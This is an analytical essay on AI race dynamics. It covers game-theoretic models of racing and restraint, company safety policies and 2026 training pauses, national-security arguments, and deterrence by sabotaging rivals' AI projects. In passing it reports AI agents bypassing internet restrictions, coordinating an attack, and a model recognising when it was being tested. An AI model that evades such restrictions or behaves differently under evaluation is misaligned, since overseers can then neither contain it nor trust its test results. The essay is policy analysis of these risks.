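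Defenders may not have long to fix vulnerable systems. Dima reports that Anthropic is adding six weeks of safety work to each new model, at least until January, and has moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. The company puts its lead over the main Chinese developers at 6 to 12 months. Some of those developers publish their weights, so an ability that American companies restrict today could be freely available within a year or so. That is long enough to update a web browser, which can install its own patches, but probably too short to replace vulnerable equipment in hospitals and power stations. A freeze would give defenders the extra years they need for this only if it also stopped the developers who are behind from catching up.

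## When holding back is a rational response to competitors

A developer that holds back while its rivals carry on gives up some of the benefits of stronger AI but still faces the dangers. The usual argument for racing is therefore that if we don't build it, they will. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this argument, which it treats as the standard reply to people who ask why developers don't simply stop. Whether the argument works depends on what each side gains by racing and how much danger its own racing adds.

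### Why racing seems to pay whatever the rival does

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the view that a state should race:

- Developers could build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
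- Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

They then express the advocates' view as a game between two countries. The table gives one country's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a side gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so each side races whatever it expects the other to do. Both get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The argument depends mainly on the order of the numbers, not their exact values.

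Many advocates of racing accept that AGI could cause a disaster that would harm everyone. The payoffs above don't show that danger separately, and including it can change the best choice.

### Adding a disaster that hits both sides

The following illustrative calculation does not come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Suppose a disaster would cause each country a loss of L. Its probability is p₁ if one country races and p₂ if both do.

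| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | −p₁L |
| Country races | 4 − p₁L | 2 − p₂L |

If the rival holds back, the country should do the same when 3 > 4 − p₁L, which means

p₁L > 1

If the rival races, the country should hold back only when −p₁L > 2 − p₂L, which means

(p₂ − p₁)L > 2

If a rival is already racing, a government deciding whether to join has to weigh only the danger that joining would add, because the rival has already created the rest. The government could therefore believe the race is very dangerous and still join it.

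If L is 20 and p₁ is 10%, racing alone now yields 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. The best response to a rival that races depends on p₂.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races, p₂ = 15% | Rival races, p₂ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Country races | 2 | −1 | −3 |

When p₂ is 15%, each country does best by making the same choice as its rival, so its decision depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to hold back. If it puts that probability at q, its expected payoff is 5q − 2 from restraint and 3q − 1 from racing, so restraint is better when q is above 50%. When p₂ is 25%, restraint is better whatever the rival does.

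The worse the disaster would be, the less trust is needed that the rival will hold back. If L were 30 and p₂ were 15%, a 20% chance that the rival would hold back would be enough. But if a second racer added no danger, restraint would never be the best response to a rival that races, however bad the disaster.

Both sides also have to believe in the danger. If L is 20, a government that put p₁ at 2% would expect to lose only 0.4 by racing alone, so it would race even against a rival it trusted completely.

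### How this compares with published models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise three of the four payoffs in their own table. They lower mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate. They raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mainly because of the benefits of cooperation. The payoff for holding back alone stays at 0. The result is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, as in the illustration with p₂ at 15%.

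The argument depends mostly on the last step, which raises the value of cooperation. Before that step, racing while the rival holds back is worth 3, the same as mutual restraint, and racing is still better than restraint if the rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. Someone who doubts that rivals can cooperate well has little reason to accept the final table.

The two authors also leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race too.

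*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a RAND model of two countries. When the countries think the downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that including cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

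In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how harmful a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of winning safely, for a country to do best by pausing. In their model of a race to superintelligence, a country that races improves its chance of winning but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. If the two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable, their formulas imply that the harm must be about 1.6 times the value of a safe win for pausing to be the best response to a rival that pauses. The threshold rises to about 8.9 times if the rival races. If the uncertainty doubles, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

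They also find cases in which the leader pauses while a country further behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. The model assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which is rather favorable to pausing. The work is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and Aguirre is one of its authors.

### Racing to the Precipice

Competitors can also choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by taking less care. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

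A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team takes slightly less care, it is more likely to win, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. These effects balance at

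s = μ / (en)

with s capped at 1. Safety falls when there are more teams, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous. It also falls when enmity is higher, because losing is then worse.

The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2, and gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
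|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams use it to decide when to take risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the second team and takes very little care when that lead is small. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to compensate.

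Adding competitors can reduce the danger when capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. The weak teams that take risks seldom win against a large field. With μ = 10 and full enmity, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

In this model, someone always builds the AI, so we can't use it to tell whether everyone could agree to hold back. It is more useful for judging a company's promise to race responsibly, because even a careful leader has a reason to become less careful when a rival is close behind.

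### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions behind racing and argue that these are reasons not to race. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid that risk if China didn't understand the technology, but then the United States wouldn't need to race. A project of that size would also be very hard to keep secret. China might hold off if it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. If China can steal the results, racing gains the United States little, and if it can't, China has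 more reason to attack.

A successful project would still be dangerous. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic if people lost control of it. To give a decisive advantage, it would also have to improve very suddenly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If people did keep control, the few who ran the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

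Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do so. This supports their claim that checks on an agreement need not be close to perfect.

Fear of extinction alone doesn't guarantee restraint. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10%.

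The argument is fairly convincing as a reply to someone who expects AI to bring a sudden and decisive advantage. It is less relevant to a government that expects AI to strengthen countries gradually and wants to stay ahead. It also depends on leaders taking the danger seriously. In the last example, a government that put its own risk of losing control at 1% would build even if it saw only a 2% chance that China would.

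### The case for racing

If a country is sure that a careless rival will race, and is itself more careful and likely to win, it could make a disaster less likely by joining. Then p₂ would be lower than p₁, and no value of L would justify restraint. Advocates of racing also care who wins, since an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage might abolish free elections and entrench its rule everywhere. They add that racing would bring AGI's large benefits sooner, and that a small lead could grow quickly once AI improves itself.

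The weakest part of the argument for racing is the belief that a careful country would make the race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* gives a reason to expect that country to take less care if the race is close. With a very large lead, though, it could still be careful, so the argument sometimes works.

Another argument is that safety research needs frontier models. Bostrom expects the research to go fastest with an AGI system to study, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention that stronger models can do some of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more powerful systems. Recent experience partly supports Bostrom's point, since studying the chatbots of 2023 could hardly have taught researchers how OpenAI's agents would coordinate an attack.

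Much of safety research is finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is useful only if the developer can stop when it is. Racing makes it harder to stop and gives researchers less time with each model. If racing doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to study each level of capability. Some problems also need more than technical work, such as a treaty, a law, or a political agreement that keeps the loser of a race from starting a war. Stronger models can't do much to speed these up.

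The need for frontier models is a strong argument against freezing AI at a low level, and a real drawback of the intermediate strategy. It is a much weaker argument for racing, because researchers can get access to a strong model and time to study it without being first. But a company with the best model doesn't have to share it, so a safety-minded rival may have to build its own.

### What companies have done

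Companies have less reason than countries to hold back, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. In the illustration, L was 20, five times the best payoff. A company that counted only its own profits might put L at about 4. With p₁ at 10%, it would expect to gain 1 and lose 0.4 by racing alone, so racing would be the better choice. This is an extreme case, since executives also want to stay alive.

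Even companies that care only about profit might hold back if the danger lasts. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety improves at its own steady speed g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Pacing means both firms advance only as fast as safety does.

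Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks with its rival's capability. Let λ be the suitably averaged risk of disaster per unit of time if the firms race.

| Risk from racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
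| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing by both |

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms give up less by pacing when the safe speed is closer to their top speed, so a smaller danger is enough to make pacing worthwhile. Between the two limits, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in a trust dilemma.

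Companies' safety policies fit the middle range fairly well. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice, notes that OpenAI had already changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

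A conditional promise can help in a trust dilemma. If a company commits to hold back as long as its rivals do, the rivals have less to fear from holding back too. But these two policies mostly set out when the company may stop being careful, and neither commits it to slow down if its competitors agree to do the same.

Companies did pause in 2026, which the original payoff table would not predict. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its training in August. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a broader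 pause in September. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

These pauses followed incidents involving the companies' own agents. Another attack could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers, so a short pause was probably in each company's interest whatever its rivals did. The pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would hold back for years, and they didn't settle the safety questions. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that OpenAI released it even though the testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

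Company leaders at least claim to want a joint slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called for slower development in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Leaders in a trust dilemma would say this, but so might leaders who had no intention of slowing down. Katzke and Futerman regard a public statement as a relatively weak commitment, because the main penalty for breaking it is lost credibility.

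Secrecy makes it harder for companies to trust each other, because a company can improve its internal models for months before anyone outside sees them. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk of disaster can't rise too high, pacing lasts only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. With a longer delay, a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

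This seems to conflict with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information increases danger. In their model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond. Real companies release AI models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is probably more realistic for now. Near the end of a race, when little time is left to respond, knowing that a rival is close could still encourage a company to take risks.

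### Why a month's pause is becoming more expensive

While people do most AI research, a one-month pause by OpenAI gives its rivals roughly a month of ordinary progress. 80,000 Hours argues that rivals will gain much more once AI does the research, because a rival could then run thousands of AI researchers day and night and make several months of progress during the pause. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, although this doesn't mean that research progresses three times as fast.

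Suppose AI makes research four times as fast, and the speed then doubles every six months. A company that pauses for a month falls behind by slightly over four months of progress at the old pace. Once it resumes, it follows the same path as its rival, a month later. Because both keep speeding up, a year later that one-month lag equals about 17 months of progress at the old pace. Continued doubling is a strong assumption, and Naam would dispute it. If the speed stayed constant, the gap would stay at four months.

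Larger gaps change the payoffs. In the original table, a country gains 1 by racing against a rival that holds back, and loses 2 by holding back against a rival that races. With L at 20, p₁ at 10% and p₂ at 25%, restraint is best whatever the rival does. If automated research doubled the gain to 2 and the loss to 4, a country would lose more by holding back against a rival that races than the expected loss of 3 that joining the race would add, so it should race too. If the rival held back, restraint would be no better than racing.

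The gap may not be so valuable in practice. A former governor of India's central bank argues in a Mint opinion article that the first company with a self-improving model might lead by only a month or two. Competitors can hire its staff and find techniques that let them overtake it, and the lead has regularly passed from one company to another. Companies can also train their models on a rival's outputs. If most of the leader's gains spread this way, a company that pauses can close much of the gap.

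Automated research could also make racing more dangerous, because people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes. If p₁ and p₂ doubled along with the gains from racing, restraint would again be best whatever the rival did. But companies can see a competitor's new model immediately, while the added risk is hard to measure and easy to doubt. They will probably notice that they have more to lose by pausing before they notice the added risk, so an agreement to slow down should be easier to reach before AI does most of the research.

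## Whether a country can stay secure without racing

Suppose China built AGI while the United States concentrated on applying existing AI and defending itself. The United States would probably lose some economic growth and export markets, but a country can recover from such losses. Advocates of racing fear that the United States would also lose the power to refuse China's demands, because China would have a decisive strategic advantage. That loss might be permanent, so the case for holding back depends heavily on how likely it is. China faces the same question about an American AGI.

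### The path to a decisive strategic advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a lead in AI could turn into dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The argument has four steps:

1. AI takes over AI research. The three authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, which on paper equals a million people. Even if progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year.
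2. The leader pulls away. At ten times the old pace, a lead of seven months is worth almost six years of ordinary progress.
3. The leader's economy grows. It can run AI workers on its chips without waiting for its population to increase, and it can use them to invent and manufacture things.
4. The leader turns its wealth and inventions into weapons that its rivals can't match.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military success. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could wreck a rival's infrastructure through cyberattacks or defeat its army with drones, but the rival would keep its nuclear deterrent. With a "strategic monopoly", the leader could also overcome that deterrent, perhaps by locating every submarine or shooting down every missile.

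Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses a similar argument to support racing. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence to give a military advantage perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, and says a healthy lead would give democracies time to be careful. That fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that close races are dangerous, but a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it up by slowing down.

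### How long leads have lasted

So far, leads in AI have been short. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A few months earlier, it had put the average lag of open models at about 3 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the lag of open models at 4 to 8 months. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts the Chinese gap at 2 to 3 months but cites no source. Anthropic's estimate is longer, at 6 to 12 months.

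The public estimates mostly compare released models, so they miss any lead that American companies have in their internal ones. Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer than it is if its developers train for the tests.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader would get far enough ahead to dominate. If AI improves through many small steps, a country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Followers can also copy the leader, most directly by stealing its model weights. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where a company at level 5 could keep out the most capable state attackers. A thief would still need enough chips and skilled staff to run and improve the stolen model.

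These are good reasons to doubt that a close competitor would lose permanently. They are less reassuring for a country that holds back, because leads were short when the followers were trying hard to catch up. A country that stopped advancing for five years could be much more than seven months behind. To catch up by copying, it would have to keep enough chips, engineers and intelligence officers to resume quickly. That seems compatible with the intermediate strategy, since adapting and running existing models takes many of the same skills and much of the same hardware.

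Automated research might still turn a short lead into a long one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would make people more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. This is a strong argument against starting automated research, but it doesn't reassure a country whose rival has already started, because the disaster would affect both.

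### When an economic lead keeps growing

A lead could also become permanent without runaway AI research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leading and a following economy, with AGI that can fully replace human workers. Wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI, and better AI encourages even wider use. But imitation and the spread of ideas help the follower catch up.

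A simplified version without hardware or investment has two gaps, one in the quality of AI and one in how widely each country uses it. Without any feedback between them, the gaps shrink at yearly rates a and b. Let β be how strongly wider use improves quality, and ρ how strongly better quality increases use. The gaps grow if

βρ > ab

In Sytsma's "development flywheel" case, β and ρ are both 0.9, and a and b are both 0.2. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows, even though each AI worker is only about as productive as a person. In the "scaling wall" case, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and a and b are both 0.25. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is about 0.063, so the lead fades.

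Nobody knows which case is more realistic. Sytsma accepts that β and ρ have no empirical precedent and tries values from 0 to 1, so the model is better for identifying which factors matter than for predicting who wins. The model also leaves out misuse and loss of control. In the model, the countermeasures of a country that is behind work much better while the gap is still small.

The model supports the idea that a country should deploy AI widely. But it assumes AGI that can replace workers entirely, so it can't show whether wide use of weaker AI would keep up with narrower use of AGI, which is the comparison that matters most for the intermediate strategy.

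### What nuclear weapons protect

Even a much richer country can't safely invade one with nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon cites North Korea as an example. It has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea abandon its weapons programme.

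To change this, AGI would have to let its owner either destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or block nearly all of them in flight. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same time. This would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together in advance. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became much better, the defender could use other means of delivery, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has been developing.

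Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried. They think AI could help find submarines and launchers, that autonomous weapons could disable command systems, and that armies relying on AI for fast decisions could escalate by mistake. These dangers may make nuclear war more likely, but they don't make a first strike safe, because a leader with a 95% chance of destroying every enemy nuclear weapon would still face a 5% chance of retaliation.

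Leaders' beliefs also matter. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, points out that a country might attack because it wrongly feared its rival was about to gain a first-strike capability. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

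Nuclear weapons also protect against only some threats. Fearon compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side shows how much nuclear risk it will accept. A government would accept a lot of risk to prevent an invasion, but probably much less to stop a cyberattack on its ports. A government also can't easily threaten a group it can't identify. Fearon is more concerned that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or run propaganda campaigns that damage trust within a society. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would have to rely on an ally.

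A nuclear-armed country that held back would therefore probably keep its independence, but it could still suffer serious harm short of conquest, so it would also need strong conventional forces and cyberdefences. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the American military use AI to support mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command" (letting junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders). Much of this looks possible with existing AI. Large numbers of cheap drones and convincing decoys, for example, don't require general AI.

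### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain power mainly by spreading important technologies through their economies, and less by inventing them first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examines three industrial revolutions.

In the first industrial revolution, cotton textiles were Britain's most famous industry, but Ding gives more credit to the spread of iron machinery through many trades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, largely because manufacturers in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. It had a broad supply of practical mechanical engineers who could use them. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, and many Americans expected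 it to overtake the United States. But the United States adopted computers more widely, helped by a larger supply of software engineers, and Japan didn't catch up.

These technologies took decades to change whole economies, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. If they are right, a rival that builds a better model a year early will gain little from that year. Armies are also slow to adopt AI, and one that takes a year to adopt a model gets little benefit from a three-month lead. Graylin, a former technology executive who now works with the Asia Society, writes that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work. He cites reports that it used a 20-month-old version of Claude to plan recent operations against Iran.

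The theory is less convincing for AGI than for today's AI. Unlike electricity, AGI could do much of the planning, programming and training that normally slows the adoption of a new technology, so it might spread much faster. Firms would still need new equipment, electricity and legal permission, and some workers and managers would resist.

Ding's history also doesn't show that a country should stay away from the frontier, since a country can try to lead in both invention and use. His theory supports holding back only to the extent that the two compete for the same chips, money and engineers, or that the frontier brings dangers that wide use doesn't.

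### China's AI Plus policy

China's "AI Plus" initiative fits Ding's theory well. The State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for it in August 2025, covering science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The government wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it wants China to have an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" by 2035.

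The percentages are hard to interpret. Smart devices include phones and cars, so China could reach 70% without much change in how its firms work. China may also miss its targets, since Ding has found in earlier work that it is considerably better at innovation than at spreading new technology. There is some evidence of wide use, though. Graylin reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has passed 100 million daily users, and that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots.

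His conclusion that the United States is chasing superintelligence while China collects practical gains is too simple, because Chinese companies want AGI too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said it is his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a step towards superintelligence. The Chinese state hasn't ruled out AGI. The AI Plus guidelines also call for stronger basic models, and in April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to take seriously the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

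But companies can pursue AGI without a national race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public statements nor known investment showed that China was racing to AGI. They add that governments were spending fairly little on frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. This was reasonable evidence about Chinese policy at the time. However, the Chinese government could redirect chips and money towards AGI fairly quickly, so another country's security shouldn't depend on China continuing to put applications first.

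### The official American case for winning

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). It argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. To win the race, it proposed less regulation, faster construction of data centres and power supplies, and exports of American AI to allies. President Trump repeated the argument in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, which he presented as an obstacle to American dominance in AI.

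This case doesn't depend on a decisive strategic advantage, because a country can benefit from setting standards and selling its technology even if nobody can ever dominate the world. The Action Plan also identified slow adoption by large organisations as a major bottleneck, which is close to Ding's view. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had gone further in 2024, when it advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

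Much of the Action Plan would still make sense for a country that held back. It could build power stations, export existing AI and help firms adopt it. The conflict is mainly over regulation, since a government that wants the fastest possible progress will see a limit on frontier models as a handicap. American companies could also lose sales under such a limit if foreign customers preferred a stronger Chinese model.

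### Alternatives to winning the race

Several writers have proposed ways for a country to stay secure without trying to reach AGI first. Only some of their proposals require the country to hold back.

| Strategy | Where the security comes from | Does it require the country to hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| A national programme for secure systems | Software and chips that people can verify | Yes, in its author's version |
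| AGI Rideout | Resilience and defences against a rival's military AI | No |
| Threatened sabotage | The ability to disable a rival's AI project | Only from a bid for dominance, and only for a time |
| Advantage through narrow AI | Military strength and surveillance | Yes, and it forces everyone else to |
| Specialisation by middle powers | Control of something the leaders need | No |

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes an "Apollo project" for secure and trustworthy AI in place of a Manhattan Project for AGI. The American government would develop security features for AI chips and better methods of formal verification, use AI to rewrite ordinary software in forms that engineers can prove secure, and fund scientific research that uses AI. Aguirre combines this project with a ban on AGI, but most of the project doesn't depend on the ban. Secure software would protect a hospital from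 a rival's hackers whether or not the United States was racing. But rewriting the software could take many years, and the rival might have stronger hacking systems before the work is finished.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) accept that AGI may arrive and want the United States to avoid disaster on the way. They propose making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. Their proposals draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI.

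Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow down, and they want to avoid disrupting American progress. Their strategy therefore supports preparing for a rival's AGI, but it doesn't show that a country could safely leave the frontier of AI development. Some defences, such as spare power supplies, would work against any attacker, but others, such as finding software flaws before an enemy does, may need models nearly as good as the enemy's.

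### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable its AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A country would first spy on the rival's projects. If one looked dangerous, the country could secretly corrupt the training data or damage the model's weights, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, it could use missiles. A developer would struggle to escape this spying and sabotage. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies could still get in.

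This strategy seems to help a country that wants to hold back, because it doesn't have to match a rival that it can stop. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify several problems:

- As training became more efficient, a developer would eventually not need a large data centre that others could find and attack.
- AI could help a developer fix flaws in its own defences. If hacking stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a small dispute could become a war.
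- Both sides would have to understand the threat and agree roughly on what would trigger it. One leader who didn't take it seriously could start a conflict.

A country that holds back has a particular problem when rivals fix their security flaws, because its hackers would have to get past defences built with stronger AI than its own.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't ask countries to stop at existing AI. They encourage countries to compete in AI-enabled weapons and chip production, and they reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want many of the dangerous abilities it would forbid. The standoff is meant to give countries a reason to accept inspections, after which development could continue more safely. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

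The standoff could also leave everyone worse off. In the simplest version of Root's model of the United States and China, each country sabotages the other even though both would grow fastest by cooperating. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. His approach is less likely to start a war but gives a country fewer options if its rival goes ahead anyway.

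### Using narrow AI to prevent AGI

Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher on existential risk, made a more extreme proposal in *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018). He thought nobody had an obvious way to make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so people needed a way to prevent one. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had suggested building a superintelligent "AI Nanny" to watch over humanity, but Turchin wanted to use narrow AI for this.

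Under his plan, the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They would then use an "AI police" system to monitor anyone who might build a dangerous AGI and stop them before they did. If it worked, this would solve a problem that most versions of the intermediate strategy leave open, which is that one country's restraint doesn't bind anyone else.

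The plan needs pervasive surveillance, and Turchin himself described the result as a global surveillance state. As training became cheaper, the system would have to watch more and more people. Whoever ran it could also use it against political opponents, so it might produce the kind of permanent tyranny that people fear from a rival's AGI. Although the plan avoids general AI, it still involves a race for dominance, and other nuclear powers would have much the same reason to attack during the first stage as they would if the superpower were building AGI.

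### What middle powers can do

Most countries can't afford to compete at the frontier, so they mainly have to choose how to depend on others. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes four options. A country can align itself with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has done by investing in American AI infrastructure in return for access to advanced models. It can share costs with its neighbours, as EU members do. It can hedge by combining several suppliers with some systems of its own, as Japan does, or it can specialise.

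Specialising here means controlling something the leading AI countries need, which could be a narrow AI product but is more often part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract manufacturer of chips. Chatham House recommends that governments concentrate on one or two such strengths, block foreign takeovers of important companies, and trade what they make for guaranteed access to frontier models. It regards Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind for over $500 million as a major strategic loss for Britain.

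Specialisation gives a country some bargaining power, but the security it provides is fragile. A superpower can put pressure on the supplier or develop a substitute, and Taiwan's importance to the chip industry doesn't remove the danger of a conflict with China. Specialisation also doesn't by itself slow the race, since machines from the Dutch company ASML help make the chips that frontier developers use. The Netherlands could instead use its position to demand limits on what those developers build, but it would need other countries' support to withstand the pressure that followed.

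## Setting limits that keep development below general AI

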